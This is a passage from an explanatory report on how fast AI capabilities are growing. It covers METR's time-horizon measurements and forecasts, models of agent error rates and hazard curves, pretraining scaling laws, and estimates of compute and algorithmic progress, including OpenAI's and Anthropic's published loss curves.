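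In November 2026 two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The strongest evidence of a further speed-up during 2026 also uses the ECI. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared internal information. According to a summary by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration after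 the one Epoch AI found.

METR's time horizons do not show a second acceleration of that size. If horizons doubled every 109 days in the earlier period, twice the pace would mean a doubling time of under two months. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's models improved faster than the frontier as a whole, which a company can do by overtaking its rivals. An acceleration of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, would also be hard to distinguish from noise in the horizons. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

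Some analysts use the ECI to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, presents one such estimate as an example of how these extrapolations mislead. It gives the best models of 1 September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, while METR measured 27 hours at a 50% success rate. The 50% horizon is usually about five times as long as the 80% horizon, so the estimate would imply a 50% horizon of over 130 hours, about five times METR's figure. Either the new tasks are much harder than the old ones for the same human time, or the link between the ECI and horizons did not hold for stronger models.

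### Whether progress looks faster depends on the scale

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the question of whether AI capability is accelerating. Answering it would require a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Each one measures something related to capability, and the same gain in score may represent more improvement in some parts of the range than in others.

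Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, progress slowed slightly when measured by METR's time horizon but sped up when measured by how difficult the tasks are for AI. The time horizon grew 12-fold from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12-fold again from there to Claude Opus 4.6, with the second increase taking three months longer. The first increase, from 5 minutes to an hour, was mostly in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. The second was entirely above that range, so the difficulty of the tasks the models could handle rose much more.

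Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis's objection does not challenge this either, as long as the claim is only about hours of human work on a given set of tasks. The objection applies when someone infers from a halved doubling time that AI is getting better twice as fast. Epoch AI's result is somewhat less vulnerable to it because three differently constructed scales change slope at about the same time, but all three rely on benchmarks and could share a distortion.

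### How past forecasts have fared

In August 2025 most of the speed-up was not yet visible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but METR's estimate for GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

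That was a fair reading of the data Greenblatt had. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and GPT-5 in August, the time horizon doubled every 126 days on the original suite and every 89 days on the 1.1 suite. The eight-hour horizon came six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

On 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra forecast what the record would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend of a little less than two doublings a year implied somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra set the median at 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the record would be over 100 hours by the end of the year on the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite. Cotra also noted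 that agents had written a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and moved a large game to a new platform, both precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

The two forecasts are close to extrapolations from different rows of METR's table. A time horizon of five hours in late November 2025 would grow to 21 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 196 days. It would reach 42 hours, just above Cotra's original 80th percentile, if it doubled every 131 days, and 114 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

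With less than a month of 2026 left, METR's figure of 27 hours for public models is close to Cotra's January median and far below the March revision. That isn't enough to call the January forecast right, because Cotra was predicting results on tasks like those in the old suite, and METR measured the 27 hours on harder ones. Cotra had also doubted that METR could build tasks able to measure agents through the end of the year. But the March revision looks too high as a forecast of what METR would publish. Cotra made it by extending a jump between two models released 2.5 months apart, one of which had a very wide interval.

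The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction by predicting too small a speed-up. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. This error is weaker evidence than a missed time-horizon forecast, because it concerns the cause of progress as well as its pace and depends on an estimate with a wide range. The group nevertheless shortened its forecasts and is looking for the error in its model.

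### An extrapolation to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, can now start from 27 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/27) = 2.63.

The dates below are extrapolations from 20 November 2026, when METR published the 27-hour result. They assume growth continues at a constant rate.

| Doubling time | Time from 27 to 167 hours | Date reached |
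| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 7.7 months | July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| 131 days | 11.3 months | Late October 2027 |
| 7 months | 18.4 months | June 2028 |

Even the latest of these dates is earlier than Kwa and colleagues' range of late 2028 to early 2031, because agents have improved so much since March 2025.

If the human times were systematically off by as much as ErnestScribbler considered, the September 2027 date would move a little over four months earlier or later. A return to a seven-month doubling time would delay it by nine months.

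The required success rate matters about as much. If 80% horizons remain about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, the best public models now have an 80% horizon of between five and six hours. Reaching 167 hours at 80% takes 2.3 more doublings than reaching it at 50%. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about May 2028.

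## Why does task length grow exponentially?

Slow, steady improvement in a model can produce exponential growth in task length, because a longer task has more steps at which the agent can fail. An agent that makes half as many errors per step can get through about twice as many steps. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, task length therefore doubles at the same intervals.

### Halving the error rate

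Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the agent finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the number of steps it completes half the time:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
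| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 100 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 |

When the error rate *e* = 1 − *p* is small, ln *p* is very close to −*e*, so *n* is about 0.693/*e*.

These gains would hardly show on a test made of single steps. Going from one step to two requires per-step accuracy to rise from 50% to 71%, but the next four doublings require smaller and smaller improvements, to 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests made of short questions can therefore make progress appear to slow when the length of task a model can do is growing exponentially.

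The formula doesn't explain why the error rate should halve at regular intervals. One possible explanation is that the error rate follows a power law, falling in proportion to *x*^(−*α*), where *x* is some input to training such as compute or data. If *x* doubles every *d* months, the error rate halves every *d*/*α* months, so exponential growth in the input produces exponential growth in task length.

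### A test with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which the model is told exactly what to do at each step. It receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

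All but the two smallest models got the first sum right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, so *p* was not constant.

Longer text accounts for some of the decline. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more errors a model made on turn 100. Even models with over 200 billion parameters did this, though they were nearly perfect when the record had no errors. This is possibly because pretraining teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list full of mistakes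 is likely to continue with another mistake. The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering.

In another test, models received many words at once and had to get the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error every 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one every 1,940. Their accuracies per step would be 99.99% and 99.95%, and this small difference would let GPT-5 handle five times as many words.

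Adding up numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work. In a real task, an agent can choose among many actions, often has more than one good plan, and can undo some of its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their addition task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### An agent's half-life

Real tasks do not come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by using human working time instead. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Its probability of success on a task of length *t* is

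*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's has only a 25% chance of completing both.

The model has one free parameter per agent, while METR's logistic fit has two. The model therefore predicts fixed ratios between an agent's horizons at different success rates, which can be tested against METR's data. For every agent, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be 1/69 of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would reach any given task length at 99% reliability about 22 months after reaching it at 50%.

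Ord drew these curves over METR's charts and, without running a formal test, judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own. In this model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, which also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's data grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively.

However, the predicted ratio of 0.322 is too high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this difference was within the noise, but other models' ratios are also below the prediction. METR usually finds a ratio of about 0.2, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found a ratio above 0.25 for only one of the ten strongest models on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

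### Do agents fail less as they go on?

One explanation is that an agent is most likely to fail early in a task. If it misunderstands the instructions or can't use the tools, it fails near the start, and if it gets past that point it has a better chance of finishing. Statisticians often describe such cases with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

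If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. Below 1 it falls during the task, and above 1 it rises.

| *k* | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | 99% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | Success at 8 times the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1/69 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 1/200 | 2.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,200 | 9% |
| 0.37 | 0.05 | 1/93,000 | 22% |

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted these curves to METR's data. Every model had a *k* below 1, and the best ones fell between 0.6 and 0.9. For the people METR timed, *k* was about 0.37. They succeeded on half of the tasks at about an hour and a half and still on more than 20% at 12 hours, close to the last row of the table. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but their *k* was no different.

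These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because *k* was below 1 for every model. But Hamilton found that the Weibull curve was no better than METR's logistic curve, since each fitted best for seven models. The two curves nearly coincide around 50% success but diverge at high reliability, where Ord's Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon was one-twentieth of the logistic estimate. So nobody knows how long a task today's agents can do with 99% reliability.

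### Tasks of mixed difficulty

The same curves can arise even if the failure rate never falls during any task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. An agent then succeeds at 45% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the agent would succeed at 20% of two-hour tasks and 4% of four-hour tasks. With the mixture, it succeeds at 36% and 25%, because nearly all its successes on longer tasks are on the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

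Zhao proved that any logistic curve of METR's kind whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even from tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works. Measuring the curve more accurately would not rule out these explanations, so Hamilton's values of *k* do not establish that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

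Errors in the recorded human completion times also flatten the curve. If a task listed at one hour really takes people four, an agent's failures on it lower its measured success rate on one-hour tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR made this point in a comment on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), and expected measured 80% horizons to rise if METR could remove the noise.

Zhao looked for more evidence in repeated runs. If each task has its own constant failure rate, an agent should pass a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it passes a similar two-hour task once. For the median model on the newer suite, passing twice was only as hard as passing a task about 1.6 times as long once. A factor below two suggests that failure rates rise during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. But the result is fragile, since it was statistically clear for nine of the ten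 strongest models on the full set of tasks and for none of them on only the tasks with measured human times.

It also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next, running the model Qwen3-8B eight times on each of 100 chains. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 87% of runs, but in only 72% when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, and researchers can't distinguish this from a failure rate that rises during the task if they only know which tasks an agent passed.

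### Recovering from mistakes

All of these calculations treat failure as final, but an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it. If it recovers from a share *c* of its errors, only *e*(1 − *c*) per step are fatal, and the number of steps it completes half the time becomes about

*n* = 0.693 / (*e*(1 − *c*)).

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and never recovers has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it recovers from 90% of its errors, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Developers can therefore double the task length by halving the share of errors that the agent fails to fix, even if it makes errors just as often.

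METR's staff found signs of this improvement when they read failed runs. The later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that over a third of 31 failures by a GPT-4 agent came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two of 32 failures by an agent using o1, an early reasoning model. In one debugging task, a GPT-4 Turbo agent misplaced a backslash and never repaired the file. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place and bungled several corrections, but then rewrote the whole file and succeeded.

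### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

Another explanation for the exponential trend does not involve steps. In METR's formula, the horizon *t*₅₀ is given by log₂ *t*₅₀ = *a*/*b*, where *a* is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task and *b* is the drop in log-odds each time task length doubles. If *b* stays the same from model to model, the horizon doubles each time *a* rises by *b*. Steady gains in ability then produce exponential growth in the horizon.

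The post *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point using only the share of HCAST tasks that each model solves, which is enough to predict METR's trend. GPT-4o solved 30% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58%. That 28-percentage-point gain corresponds to a horizon 12 times as long on the newer suite, because METR's tasks range from minutes to many hours and solving more of them means solving much longer ones.

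By this account, the growth is exponential because each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by about the same amount. METR's tasks roughly fit this pattern outside the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, but tasks that take weeks might not.

### Which curve fits the trend?

Kwa and colleagues compared several curves for the growth of horizons over time. An exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while a straight line in hours and a hyperbola fitted badly. They also considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. This curve can always fit at least as well as an exponential, because it includes the exponential as a special case. But they had only 12 models and the exponential already fitted well, so they thought extra parameters would mostly fit noise.

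A logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling *L*, presents a different problem. Its formula is

*N*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling. Long before *t*₀ this is almost exactly *L*e^(−*r t*₀) × e^(*r t*), an exponential. Early data determine *r* and the product *L*e^(−*r t*₀), but a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives the same product. METR notes that small differences in the early data can therefore produce wildly different ceilings.

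The shortfall is also hard to detect. A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. If the ceiling were 270 hours, a measured horizon of 27 hours would be only 10% below the exponential. At 135 hours, the measurement would be half the exponential's value, but METR's estimates have historically had an error of about a factor of two in each direction. A series of models would reveal the bend sooner than a single model, since their errors tend to go in the same direction, but horizons could still get close to the ceiling before anyone could detect it.

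Moss tested how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve, using METR's data as of February 2026. Four curves fitted about equally well: an exponential, two that allow growth to speed up, and one that levels off. The exponential reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, and one of the accelerating curves reached it in December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reached one month. Kwa replied that Moss had left out models from before 2023, and guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster curve would fit the whole record best. Moss added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

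### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Kwa and colleagues argue that the exponential trend must eventually be too slow. If developers build an AI that can do every task a human expert can, however long, at least half the time, its 50% horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially before such a system arrived.

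Better recovery from errors could make the horizon grow faster than exponentially. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, raising *c*, the share of errors it corrects, from 90% to 99% lengthens the horizon from 693 steps to 6,931, and at 100% there is no limit. If *c* rose by a fixed number of percentage points each year, it would reach 100% on a definite date, and the horizon would become infinite. The horizon could also rise sharply if very long tasks stopped getting harder with length, as Cotra suggests they might when agents can divide them into shorter pieces. AI that speeds up AI research could add to the acceleration.

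But *c* doesn't have to rise that way. If the share of unfixed errors halves at regular intervals, as an error rate might, the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace and never becomes infinite. An agent also has to notice a mistake before it can fix it. Kwa and colleagues found that agents often couldn't judge whether their solutions were right without tests or other clear feedback, and long projects contain many decisions that lack such feedback.

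People are also a questionable example of an infinite horizon. Those METR timed had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours of work. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up. Still, an AI that matched these people's success rates would have a finite horizon. To have an infinite one, an AI would have to succeed at least half the time on tasks of every length, which is a higher standard than matching an average professional on each task.

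Even if the argument is right, it gives no date, because horizons could grow exponentially for years before their growth becomes faster than exponential. Moss tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite time and found that the data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start.

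## How much comes from more training compute and better algorithms?

Developers have improved pretrained models by training them with more compute and more efficient algorithms. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to five-fold a year for over a decade, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. In one recent sample of models, better pretraining accounted for about half of the gains in capability, and the rest came from what developers did after pretraining.

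### The scaling law

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it assigns "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 90%, the loss is 0.11. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

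As developers use more compute, the loss falls along a predictable curve, the scaling law:

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*k*).

*C* is the training compute. *E* is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove, because many different words could reasonably follow a phrase like "I really like". The rest is the reducible loss. *A* sets its size, and the exponent *k* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers find *E*, *A* and *k* by training a series of models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses. They can then forecast the loss of a much larger model before training it.

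Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives this law from a more detailed one, in which a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens has the loss

*E* + *aN*^(−*α*) + *bD*^(−*β*).

Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to train on less text. One balance between model size and amount of text gives the lowest loss, and at that balance *k* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*). The simple law therefore assumes that developers choose this balance. A model that is too big for its training text has a higher loss than the law predicts.

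In a worked example, Lu sets *k* to 0.063. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 14%, because 10^(−0.063) is about 0.865.

| Training compute | Reducible loss left | Cut since the row above, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | |
| 10 times | 86.5% | 13.5 |
| 100 times | 74.8% | 11.7 |
| 1,000 times | 64.7% | 10.1 |
| 10,000 times | 56.0% | 8.7 |

Each row needs ten times as much compute as the one above but reduces the loss by less. Adding the same amount of compute every year would soon barely reduce the loss, so steady progress requires multiplying the inputs. Halving the reducible loss would take about 60,000 times as much compute (2^(1/0.063)).

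That last figure depends heavily on the exponent. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28 to their own models, which makes *k* about 0.154. With that value, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving the loss takes only about 90 times the compute. The exponent varies with the training text and the fitting method, so one study's value may not hold for another company's models.

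### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. OpenAI's models fit this rate. The company reported using about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is a 65-fold increase in under three years, or about 4.5-fold a year. With Lu's exponent, growth at this rate cuts the reducible loss by about 9% a year.

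More recent figures are much less certain because the leading companies stopped publishing their training compute. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification by McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

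If compute had kept growing 4.5-fold a year after GPT-4, the largest runs would have reached about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations by March 2026. Most of the year's Claude models used less than an eighteenth of that, and less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. So a company can reach the frontier with far less compute than the old trend implies. The largest runs may still be growing as fast as before, since Anthropic's biggest models may be among the exceptions and other companies may use more compute.

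Outsiders had overestimated the training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training runs, had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov tried to reconcile the disclosure with Anthropic's prices by assuming a smaller model, less training text and less efficient use of chips when serving customers. Several combinations of these would fit the prices, so a model's price is a poor guide to its training compute.

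### Effective compute and compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improvement that gives the same model quality for a fraction of the compute. With a multiplier of 3, a run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model as good as one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ before. If *M* is the product of all the multipliers found since some reference date, the scaling law becomes

loss = *E* + *A* × (*MC*)^(−*k*).

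The product *MC* is the effective compute, the amount of compute needed to train the same model with the reference date's algorithms. Because the two factors multiply, effective compute grows almost 13-fold a year if compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. With *k* at 0.063, the reducible loss then falls by about 15% a year.

Better chips let a developer buy more operations with the same money or electricity, but they don't change how many operations a model needs. Lu combines improvements in chips and algorithms into one measure, training work per unit of energy. Its growth comes from better chips, arithmetic with fewer digits, designs that use only part of the model for each token, and software that keeps the chips busy.

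Lu then considers what happens if developers use the same amount of energy every year, treating all the accumulated compute as a single long training run. Without any gain in efficiency, ten years of training would cut the reducible loss by only 14%. If efficiency doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, the cut would be 25%, and if it doubled every 16 months, 31%. Lu concludes that continued progress requires repeated doublings of efficiency. This follows directly from the scaling law if the energy budget is fixed, but developers have also been increasing their budgets, so the past trend did not depend on efficiency alone.

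### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute it took to reach the same level of performance in different years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, did this for image recognition in 2020. They counted the operations that later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months.

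Language models are harder to compare this way, because researchers rarely train successive generations to exactly the same loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) instead fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, adding terms for yearly gains in how efficiently models use parameters and data. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. It also found that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

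Estimates for the past two years are mostly guesses by people who have seen or heard about private results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the gain at perhaps fourfold a year in January 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of a tenfold gain.

| Estimate | What it covers | Time to halve the compute needed | Gain in one year |
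| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Amodei's guess | Leading language models, early 2025 | 6 months | 4 times |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | Leading language models, 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimates in the table measure different things with different methods, so their rise from top to bottom doesn't show that algorithmic progress has sped up. The choice of measure can change the result greatly. Lu cites a finding from the *AI Index*, an annual report on trends in AI, that the price of running a model with GPT-3.5's score on one popular benchmark fell more than 280-fold in two years. That means the price halved about every three months, but the price of using a finished model depends on chips, competition and model size as well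 as on training methods.

Other evidence does suggest that algorithms have recently mattered more than compute. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks greater compute efficiency is a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 were worth about a factor of three.

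### Why the two are hard to separate

Ho and colleagues' method assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with an estimate, drawn from Ho and colleagues, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they trained small models without some of the period's main innovations and measured how much extra compute each model needed. Together, these innovations explained a gain of less than 10-fold. Others they found in the literature explained a further gain of less than 10-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

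They traced most of the missing gain to the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformers behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers was modest in small runs but grew with scale. When they extrapolated it to the largest runs of 2023, they could explain a total gain of 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. For people training small models, algorithms had improved much more slowly than the headline figure implies.

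The scaling law shows how this can happen. Suppose the reducible loss is *A*₁*C*^(−*k*₁) with the old algorithm and *A*₂*C*^(−*k*₂) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the old algorithm needs to match a new run of size *C*. Dividing that by *C* gives the multiplier:

(*A*₁/*A*₂)^(1/*k*₁) × *C*^(*k*₂/*k*₁ − 1).

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is 25% larger, the multiplier grows by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, each time compute grows tenfold. It grows about 32-fold over a millionfold increase in compute, even with no new algorithms.

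There is then no unique way to divide the credit. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the algorithmic gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3. But the gain is only 2.5 if measured at the 2025 level of 10²⁵ operations, because the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match what the 2026 algorithms produce with 10²⁵.

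Effective compute has grown tenfold in both calculations. The first splits this into a factor of 3 from compute and 3.3 from algorithms. The second splits it into 4 from compute and 2.5 from algorithms, because it counts the extra benefit of using the new algorithms with a larger budget as part of the gain from compute. Neither calculation is wrong. The first measures how much a company gains from new algorithms in the models it actually trains, and the second measures how much it would gain from them if its compute stopped growing.

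Davidson thinks companies probably use the first method but repeat it every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so the two answers stay close. But over the 11 years that Ho and colleagues studied, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of millions, so the two answers could differ enormously.

The drivers also depend on each other. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and an algorithm that works in a small test may fail in a large run. Better selection of training text counts as algorithmic progress because it lowers the loss for the same compute, even if the training program hasn't changed.

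### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer how quickly the leading companies' pretrained models were improving. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 and for an unreleased internal model. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts data, should be one of the best measures of progress. Pachocki also proposed using the loss to set shared limits on the pace of development, which is why OpenAI gave up some secrecy.

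OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same set of code from the company's own codebase, which it kept out of training. Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than the models released around it, but steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the lines meet in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, it fell further in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR has since given a range of four to ten times,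 depending on how the trend is fitted.

If effective compute multiplies by the same factor every year, a scaling law predicts that the reducible part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the loss curve gradually flattens. For the curve to bend downwards instead, OpenAI must have increased its effective compute faster than before, or something else must have changed.

The slow years are about as surprising as the fast ones. Several of OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025 had a loss of about 0.9. Had effective compute grown 13-fold a year, with *k* at 0.063, the loss should have fallen by 0.13 a year if none of it was irreducible, or by 0.07 if half of it was. It fell by only 0.022 a year. This value of *k* comes from other data and may not apply to OpenAI's code, but the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI was improving its pretrained models more slowly than the industry's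 long-run trend. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after the pretraining stage.

Anthropic's curve supports this reading. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published it on 4 December in reply to Pachocki, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve runs from the first Claude to the company's strongest internal models. Anthropic used different test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They attribute part of the difference to the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat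 and Anthropic's kept falling.

### What made OpenAI's loss fall faster?

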